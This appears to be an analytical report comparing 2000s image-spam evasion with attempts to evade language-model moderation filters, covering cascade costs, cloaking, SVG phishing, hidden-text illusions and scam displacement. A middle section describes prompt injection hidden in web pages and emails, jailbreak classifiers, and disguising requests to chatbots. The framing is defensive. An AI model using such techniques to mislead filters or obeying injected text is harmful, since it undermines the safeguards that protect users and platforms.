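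This flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, and recommends them for more complex risks. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) goes further and argues that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough to rely on without thorough evaluation. To be about 95% confident that a reworded policy has a false positive rate below 0.1%, a platform has to run it on 3,000 legitimate posts and get no false positives. It should repeat the test after each change in wording.

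Retraining has become faster as well, which narrows the gap. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. With a few hundred examples, a model trained this way often matched a conventionally trained one that had learned from tens of thousands. They then picked out the examples on which the untrained model gave inconsistent answers. Training on 61 of these gave an F1 score of 88%, compared with 87% for the full set of 677. Finding inconsistent answers doesn't require labels, so experts would have to label only the 61. A platform could rewrite its policy the same day, then train a better filter within a week or two if experts were already available.

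### What a million pictures a day would cost

In 2007 a provider that received a million pictures a day needed about 35 processors to run OCR on all of them. The amount of computation a vision-language model needs depends on the number of tokens, the small units of text or image it processes. Liu and colleagues measured 4,600 tokens a second on one graphics processor (GPU) while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a moderation task. Running a finished model should be faster, because training includes extra work.

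If the policy, the picture and the answer total 2,000 tokens, a million pictures need two billion tokens, or about 121 hours of GPU time. At a rental price of $3 an hour per GPU, that costs about $362. Five GPUs running day and night could do it in about a day.

A cheap first stage reduces the cost of filtering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of Anthropic's chatbot filter in which the first model cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The table applies those proportions to the pictures. It also shows the results with a simple 2007-style image classifier as the first stage, which needs 5 milliseconds of ordinary processor time per picture.

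| Arrangement | First stage, per day | Vision-language model, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model on every picture | – | $362 | $362 |
| Smaller language model first, 10% passed on | $121 | $36 | $157 |
| Simple image classifier first, 10% passed on | under $1 | $36 | about $37 |

With the smaller language model, the first stage accounts for 77% of the total compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Reducing the compute used by the first stage would therefore save far more than passing on fewer pictures. Cunningham and colleagues cut their compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with their earlier single classifier. A newer second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

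For a provider with a million pictures a day, $362 is not much, and the provider might well skip the first stage. At 100 billion items a quarter, the same price per item would total about $390,000 a day. OpenAI warns that its policy-reading models are hard to use on all of a platform's content for this reason. A company can also run part of the filter on its users' computers. Google's *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* describes a small language model that runs on the user's computer as part of Chrome's protection.

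The better model examines only the pictures that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95% of the bad pictures and the second recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted many false alarms, which the second stage could correct before any user noticed. A simple image classifier used as the first stage would also have to produce many false alarms. If it had to send half of all pictures to the second stage to catch enough of the bad ones, that arrangement would cost about $181 a day, more than the one with the smaller language model.

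### Content that the model takes as an instruction

An OCR filter could misread the text in a picture, but it had no way to follow instructions written there. If a spammer had put a command to the filter in an image, gocr would have converted it to characters, and the plug-in would have searched them for "stock" and "money" as usual.

A language model receives its instructions and the content it has to judge in the same form. In Liu and colleagues' design, both are parts of one prompt. The person who writes the content can therefore include text that the model may treat as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft (2025) notes in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that this text can come from a web page, an email or a shared document, and that the sender can hide it from people, as spammers hide innocent words.

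How much damage this does depends on what the model can do. If it only labels posts, the worst outcome is a wrong label that leaves a bad post up. An assistant with access to a person's files can do more harm. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Microsoft's search index includes hidden text in emails, so Copilot, the company's assistant, can use that text when answering the user's questions.

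Developers have several defences. They can train a model to give the service's instructions priority over anything in the content, and mark where the content begins and ends. They can limit the model's output to yes or no, as Musubi did. They can render the message first and discard whatever a person couldn't see, although this doesn't remove visible instructions. They can also keep some filters that don't follow instructions, such as blocklists.

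Another option is to look for the instructions themselves. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that its mail filter would treat an email containing a prompt injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantine it by default. The Cagliari researchers used similar reasoning when they treated deliberately damaged text as evidence of spam. Legitimate emails rarely contain commands to a machine, but some do, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack as an example. Microsoft's notice explains how administrators can report wrongly quarantined mail but gives no detection or false positive rates.

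The best measurements come from the related problem of jailbreaks, where Anthropic's separate classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The attacker in those tests was the chatbot's user, asking for forbidden information, so the figures don't measure how well a moderation model resists instructions inside a post. They do suggest that a second model, trained to recognise manipulation, can stop most attempts that get past the first. However, the second model also reads the attacker's text. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* lists prompt injection as one reason a policy in a prompt can't guarantee the result.

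## Which moves have returned against language-model filters, and which have not

Spammers in the 2000s used a small set of moves against filters, most of which would still be possible against a language model. A move counts as returned if somebody documented it in real use in 2025 or 2026, and its return counts as only plausible if the conditions for it exist but nobody has published a case.

Most of the evidence concerns fraud in email and advertising, because companies and governments count fraud more carefully than hate speech or propaganda. Companies also mainly describe attacks they caught. Their filters usually combine language models with older methods, so we seldom know which part an attacker was trying to evade.

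### Formats that filters check less

In 2007 spammers put their pictures promoting stocks inside PDFs once filters could recognise the pictures. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a similar move to SVG files. An SVG is a picture written as text instructions, and it can contain a program that runs when the recipient opens it. On 18 August 2025 Microsoft detected a criminal using a small company's hijacked email account to send SVGs named to look like PDFs. Opening one led to a CAPTCHA page. Microsoft blocked the campaign before it could see the page after that, but thinks that page would have been a fake sign-in page.

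Microsoft calls SVGs an emerging format in phishing, and its 2026 figures for QR codes show criminals alternating between PDF and Word files. These examples show that format switching has returned in email, although in the SVG campaign it did not get the messages past Microsoft's filter.

It is plausible, but not established, that people on social media put hateful text into pictures to avoid text filters. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OCR systems often fail to extract the words in memes, which gives people a reason to do this. But people also make memes because they are funny or easy to share, so a hateful meme is not in itself evidence that somebody was avoiding a text filter.

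### When the filter and the audience see different things

In 2006, a filter that examined only the first frame of an animated GIF found noise, while the recipient saw an advertisement. The SVG campaign also exploited a difference between what the recipient saw and what the file contained. Its file included a fake business dashboard, with chart bars and month labels, that the recipient couldn't see because it was completely transparent. Anyone who glanced at the code would have found what looked like a sales report.

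Some advertisers use a more effective version called cloaking, in which a website shows harmless content to a platform's reviewers and different content to its users. In February 2026, Meta sued a Vietnam-based advertiser over cloaking. According to Meta (2026), his advertisements offered large discounts on brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey. Victims entered their card details for goods that never arrived, and were then charged repeatedly.

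Cloaking is harder to counter than an animated GIF. Everyone received the same GIF file, so FuzzyOCR could work out what the recipient would see. The operator of a cloaked site chooses which page to send after learning who is visiting, so a filter can render the page perfectly and still get the innocent version. The platform has to make its visit indistinguishable from an ordinary customer's, or wait for users to complain. Meta says its newer tools use AI to help detect cloaking, but gives no detection rate.

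Criminals have also started to target the language model itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported its first real case of web-page content meant to mislead an AI system that reviews advertisements. One case can't show how common such attacks are, but cloaking and invisible text show that the content a filter processes can again differ from what people see.

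### Many versions of one scam

In 2006 a spammer needed special software to turn one template into millions of pictures. Advertising platforms now offer every customer a similar tool. A reporter described in the Taipei Times (2025) how he placed test scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. He wrote only a question about big returns, and Meta's Advantage+ feature then used AI to generate alternative versions that might be more enticing.

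Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that scammers use generative AI to produce deceptive ads "at scale". In 2025 Google removed 602 million ads for violations closely associated with scams and suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads that year, according to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook, WhatsApp* (2026). Neither total shows how many of the ads were copies of one another. The best evidence on that comes from the security vendor Norton, whose *Meta scam ads* found that near-identical versions keep appearing after Meta takes down individual ads.

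Easily made variations of the same image have returned, and many of the changes still seem as small as they were in 2006. A fuzzy hash should catch near-identical pictures, so their reappearance may depend as much on how a platform uses its records as on how well its models interpret images.

Language models also let scammers vary the pitch itself. Storm's operators could fill slots in a template from word lists, but a person had to write the template. A scammer can now ask a model for a different story, product and picture for every account, so filters have no template to match.

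The scammer still needs the reader to do something. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes some investment scams that begin with an offer to teach people how to invest, and others that use WhatsApp groups full of fake testimonials. A model that applies a written policy can look for the promise of profit or the invitation to a private group, whatever the wording. New wording should therefore help scammers evade fingerprint matching more than it helps them evade such a model, but nobody has published a test comparing the two.

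Varying an image's meaning through its caption is a bigger change. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) gives the example of a generated picture of a protest, which may be harmless with an accurate caption but becomes disinformation when the caption assigns it to a different event. The pixels are the same in both posts and the false caption may contain no suspicious words, so a filter has to know what happened at the event to recognise the problem. Image spam had no equivalent, because an advertisement for pills was spam whatever the sender wrote beneath it.

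### Testing against the filter

Edge suspected in 2006 that spammers were running their messages through SpamAssassin before sending them. Anyone can now download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and test a post the same way before publishing it. This makes a return of private testing plausible, but there is no published case of it from 2025 or 2026.

A private test would also be less useful than it was with SpamAssassin, because thousands of mail servers ran SpamAssassin with the same default rules, whereas a platform adds its own policy, the account's history and other checks. A post that passes the public model may still fail on the platform, just as a message that passed a public spam filter could fail Graham's personal one.

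The evidence is better for repeated attempts on the platforms themselves. A Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents from the previous four years (Carrier Management, 2025) found that customers needed only an account to buy most advertisements. Opening one required an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta might not check. A banned advertiser could sign up again. Each rejection gives the advertiser a little information about the filter.

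Faster reviews make this information easier to collect. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new ads of one common type instantly. This helps honest businesses that break a rule by accident, but scammers also learn within moments whether an ad has passed. The platform can compensate by making each attempt harder. Suppose a scammer's ad is rejected 20 times before a version passes. If the platform closes the account after each rejection and checks the identity of every new customer, the scammer needs 20 more identities. If the scammer can open new accounts freely, the same tests take only time.

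Some people sell help with evading filters. Meta sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners who had offered to restore banned accounts or rented out trusted ones. It also sued a Brazilian group that allegedly used deepfakes of a well-known doctor to advertise health products and sold courses teaching the same tactics. In 2006, the equivalent sellers offered software that randomised pictures.

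### Text that people can read and models miss

Distorted text was the main trick of image spam, but its old form has lost most of its value. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes distorted-text puzzles as obsolete because neural networks learned to solve them with superhuman accuracy. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that current models that accept images also have little trouble with them. The crooked letters and stray lines in 2006 image spam had to be easier to read than a CAPTCHA, so they would probably not stop a current vision-language model.

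People can still read some pictures that models misread. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (*Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, 2026) showed 300 pictures to ten people and to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, once at 512 by 512 pixels and once at 64 by 64. Each picture contained two texts in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. The table gives the share of texts that each group transcribed without mistakes.

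| Text and picture size | People | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined text, large picture | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| Shaded text, large picture | 96.3% | 0% to 1% |
| Outlined text, small picture | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded text, small picture | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

Telling the models where the shaded text was and how to look for it hardly helped. On the large pictures, the best model's share of perfect transcriptions rose from 0% to 1%, although several models came somewhat closer to the right text. Sometimes the models recognised a few letters and guessed the others, but more often they produced an unrelated phrase. A filter that relied on such a transcription could flag somebody for words that weren't in the picture.

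A filter can counter this by shrinking the picture, which removes the outlines and lets the models read the shading almost perfectly. It would need to examine both sizes, since the outlined text disappears from the small one. The small picture has only one sixty-fourth as many pixels, so examining it should add little computation. FuzzyOCR's developers responded to the light "snow" of 2006 in a similar way, by having the software clean the picture before reading it.

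İncidelen and colleagues used only English text in one style of lettering, and they did not investigate whether anyone uses the technique to evade moderation. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of people spreading a related type of picture, an AI-generated scene in which the broad pattern of light and dark forms a hate symbol or slogan. Qu, Yang and colleagues tested existing filters on 1,571 such pictures. The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 24.5% of the hidden symbols and 20.9% of the hidden words, and no vision-language model flagged more than about 10% of either.

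Those models are now old, and simple image processing helped them a great deal. Blurring the pictures and then increasing the contrast raised one model's detection rate from 3% to 70%. But this figure covers only hateful pictures, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the model would have flagged after the same processing.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) included harmless pictures with hidden digits. Its program makes seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one, a black-and-white one and one that shows the edges. The program learns which versions to rely on for each picture, and compares the versions with a library of known slurs and symbols, much as Wang's system compared new pictures with known spam.

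They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures the filter catches and the share of harmless ones it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. Fixed image filters without training reached at most about 60%, a model trained on the original pictures reached 79.5%, and the full system reached 93.2%.

*Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (2026) found that resolution also strongly predicted whether vision-language models missed harmful pictures made out of typed characters. The models failed on different pictures, so combining several might work better than using any one alone. Wang had found the same with three simple image filters.

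The gap between what people and filters can read has narrowed, and its cause has changed. OCR programs in 2006 failed because fine lines and specks interfered with the letters. Recent models fail when they follow the fine detail and miss the broad shape. Hateful illusions show that such pictures have a real use, but nobody has published a count of them. There is also no sign that scammers have adopted them, perhaps because an advertiser gains little from a message that customers must squint to see.

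### Obfuscation that gives itself away

The Cagliari researchers had treated damaged letters as a sign of spam, and Microsoft used the same reasoning against the SVG campaign. The file disguised its instructions as a long series of business words, such as "revenue" and "shares", a method Microsoft had not seen before. Microsoft treated the obfuscation itself as one of several warning signs, so the filter did not need to decode the words.

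The disguise may also contain extra traces of having been written by a language model. Microsoft's researchers pointed to long, repetitive names and needlessly complicated code, and suggested that filters could look for these features. They relied partly on the company's own AI tool to conclude that a language model wrote the code, so that conclusion is an informed guess. The defence itself has returned, though this has been shown only in one limited campaign.

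It works less well for pictures, because people also hide things in pictures for fun. In Chen and Soydaner's test, the filter accepted 90.6% of the harmless illusions, which implies that it caught about 95.8% of the hateful ones. If people posted 1,000 illusions and 100 were hateful, the filter would catch about 96 of those but also flag about 85 harmless ones, so nearly half of the pictures it flagged would be harmless.

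Text can also be damaged by accident. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that text in AI-generated pictures may contain misspelled words and distorted characters, which can keep a moderation system from recognising part of a harmful message. A birthday card made with the same generator could contain similar errors, so damaged text is weaker evidence of bad intent than it was in 2007.

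### Who sent it and where it leads

In 2007, when SpamAssassin's OCR plug-in failed, it still caught most image spam with the help of blocklists and other checks. The more recent SVG campaign also had warning signs that didn't depend on how cleverly the attacker had disguised the file. Its messages listed the same address as sender and recipient, with the real targets in a hidden field. The attachment led to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing, and the site tracked its visitors in a suspicious way.

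Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* examined ads for apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, which Meta bans. At least 5,909 of the ads promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. A list of those names would have flagged more than half of the sample without examining the images. The sample contained only ads that Meta had allowed to run, so this share isn't a detection rate for all such ads.

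Meta's own research, as Reuters describes it, also found that information about the sender helps identify bad advertisements. In a 2022 analysis, 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or "low quality" products. In Taiwan, advertisers who had not verified their identity produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had. Google's models use account age, behaviour and campaign patterns as well as the content of an advertisement.

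It is less clear whether these signals still outperform content analysis. In Meta's tests, compulsory verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%, so most of them remained. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. But these can't be attributed to the verification rule alone, because the government had also threatened large fines, built its own AI system to scan advertisements and set up a website where citizens could report fraud.

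Google has partly moved in the opposite direction. It suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, down about 36% from 39.2 million in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*. Google says that Gemini is better at identifying the intent behind an advertisement, which lets the company punish accounts more selectively, and that wrongful suspensions fell by 80%. That improvement could explain the whole drop only if about 46% of all suspensions in 2024 were mistakes. Google has therefore probably also begun to remove individual advertisements where it would once have closed the account.

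Criminals can also use someone else's good reputation. The SVG emails came from a real company's account, and the business partners that received Meta's warning were renting out trusted accounts. The Record reports that Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. If it succeeds, a stolen or rented identity will become more valuable to scammers.

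It is well established that sender and behaviour signals are useful, but not that they work better than language models. Settling the question would take a test like the one Biggio and colleagues ran in 2007, with each part of the filter switched off in turn, and no large platform has published one.

### Where blocked scams go

In 2007 other spam replaced image spam almost message for message. Taiwan's verification rule similarly shifted scam advertisements to other countries. Many scammers had selected several countries for the same advertisement, so when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system automatically showed the advertisement more often elsewhere. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue and acknowledged in an internal document that the harm moved too. The Taipei Times reporter could not target his test advertisements at Taiwan or Singapore without verification,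 but he could target the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil.

This is good evidence of displacement, but it differs from image spam in two ways. Meta's system moved the advertisements itself, whereas the spammers of 2007 had to redesign their messages. Also, an identity check caused the displacement, so it doesn't show what happens when a language model gets better at recognising scams.

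US fraud figures are consistent with criminals having moved from email to social media. The table combines the FTC's 2025 figures with the losses reported in Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). The percentages are shares of the reports in which people lost money.

| How the scammer made contact | Share of reports | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
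| Website or app | 31% | $1.1 billion |
| Social media | 28% | $2.1 billion |
| Phone call | 11% | $1.1 billion |
| Email | 10% | $569 million |
| Text message | 7% | $639 million |

Losses that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025. Better email filters could have contributed, but so could the larger audience on social media or the ease of targeting people by age and interests. Language-model filters can't be the main cause, because about half of the increase came before platforms began using them. Losses had already reached $1.2 billion by 2022. It remains plausible that scammers move elsewhere when a language-model filter improves, but there is no direct evidence of this so far.

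### When software does the decoding

Spammers could distort a picture only so much before their customers stopped being willing to read it. The criminals behind the SVG campaign did not have this limit, because the recipient's browser turned the coded business words back into instructions and the recipient never had to read them. The visible part of the scam, a notice about a shared file, was in plain English.

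Spammers had to keep image spam legible to people, whereas a chatbot can decode text that people would find hard to read. It is therefore plausible that attackers can disguise requests to chatbots more heavily than spammers could disguise their messages, but the companies' published figures do not separate disguised requests from other jailbreaks.

There is a limit to how well a request can be disguised, because the chatbot has to understand it to answer it, and a filter with the same abilities could understand it too. The risk is greatest when a company saves money by using a much weaker model to screen requests to a strong one. Anthropic's probes reduce this risk because they use the chatbot's own internal activations. A filter can also check the reply, which gives it a second chance to detect what the request was about.

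### One answer instead of millions of messages

Storm's operators had to send millions of messages for each sale, which gave filter makers plenty of copies to collect and compare. A person who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may need only one complete answer, in which case filter makers have no batch of similar messages to compare.

A filter that stops 99% of bad items is less useful against someone who needs a single answer than against a spammer. A spammer who sends a million messages gets 10,000 through and loses 99% of the sales. Someone who needs one answer, and whose attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

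But repeated attempts leave a pattern. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the company closes an account after three blocked requests, each account gives the attacker only about a 3% chance of success, so an attacker would need 34 accounts on average. Real attempts are not independent, and real filters such as Anthropic's can do much better than 99%. Still, the example shows why an account's history can be useful even when every request is worded differently.

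Some other kinds of abuse still depend on volume. Propagandists and people selling fake investments want to reach a large audience. A harasser with one target is closer to the chatbot case, because a single message can do the damage.

### Stopping the money

The SEC has recently suspended trading in companies whose shares were touted on social media, as it did in 2007 with companies that spammers had promoted. The SEC's *Trading Suspensions* (2025) announces a suspension of QMMM, a company with offices in Hong Kong, because unknown people had recommended its shares in a way that appeared designed to inflate the price. Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026) reports that the shares had traded between $1 and $4 for a year, then rose to $207 and fell 66% to $71 within a week.

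By late April 2026 the SEC had suspended trading in 14 such companies. Each suspension could last only ten business days, but the stock exchanges then kept trading halted, and none of the 14 had reopened. Manipulators who still owned shares could not sell them for months, but those who had already sold lost nothing, as in 2007.

The fraud has continued. On 12 June 2026 the SEC suspended trading in another company, Happy City Holdings, in almost the same words, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Happy City Holdings (HCHL) SEC Trading Suspension* (2026). There might otherwise have been more cases, but nobody has published a comparison like the one Hu and colleagues made for 2007.

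Suspensions can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. All 14 companies denied taking part in any manipulation, and their ordinary shareholders can't sell their shares. Nasdaq has proposed a rule that would let it delist a company even if the manipulators had no known connection to it.

Other scams can be stopped at different points. Meta suspended the payment methods of the advertisers it sued in February. In 2025, victims most often paid scammers by credit card but lost the most money through bank payments, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Banks and card companies can therefore stop some payments after a filter has missed the scam. Reuters points out that cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to trace, have helped fraud grow.

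Someone who posts a racist slur usually isn't selling anything, so there is no payment to block. Propaganda sometimes does involve a payment. Before the 2016 US election, some Russian advertisers who posed as American activists paid Facebook in roubles. Since 2018 the company has required proof of identity and a confirmed US address from anyone who buys political advertisements there. This check covers paid propaganda but not ordinary posts from free accounts.

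### The case against the comparison

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with image spam is that a social media company has much more power than the operator of a mail server. It can require identification, limit how many people see an advertisement and refuse the advertiser's money. If scams continue anyway, the cause may be the company's incentives rather than what its filters can read.

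Reuters provides a lot of evidence for this view. Meta's internal documents suggest the company could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. Meta estimated the cost at about $2 billion and feared losing up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion at the previous year's level. Advertisements that Meta considered high-risk brought in as much as $7 billion a year. A mail provider, by contrast, earned nothing from the spam it delivered and had to pay to store it.

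Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profits there. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline, which it could do without improving its models.

The documents are also a reason to be cautious about companies' own figures. After Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching its public ad library for scams, its staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found, so the results looked cleaner than the platform as a whole. Meta replies that it removed those ads from its platforms too, that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that user reports of scams fell by half within a year.

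This objection is right about totals. The number of scam advertisements on a platform doesn't measure how good its language model is, and the collapse of image spam within six months is no basis for predicting that scams will do the same. But incentives do not explain why one advertiser shows reviewers a different website or why a phisher hides a sham dashboard in a picture. Both were responding to a filter, as the spammers of 2006 were. The SEC may also have helped end image spam by making stock fraud less profitable while filters were improving.

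Another objection is that people mostly agreed on what counted as image spam, but they disagree about satire, insults and political claims. A filter may read a bitter joke correctly and still misjudge it, and human moderators may too. Image spam is a useful precedent only when someone is trying to hide a message from the filter, and most arguments about moderation concern messages that everyone can see.
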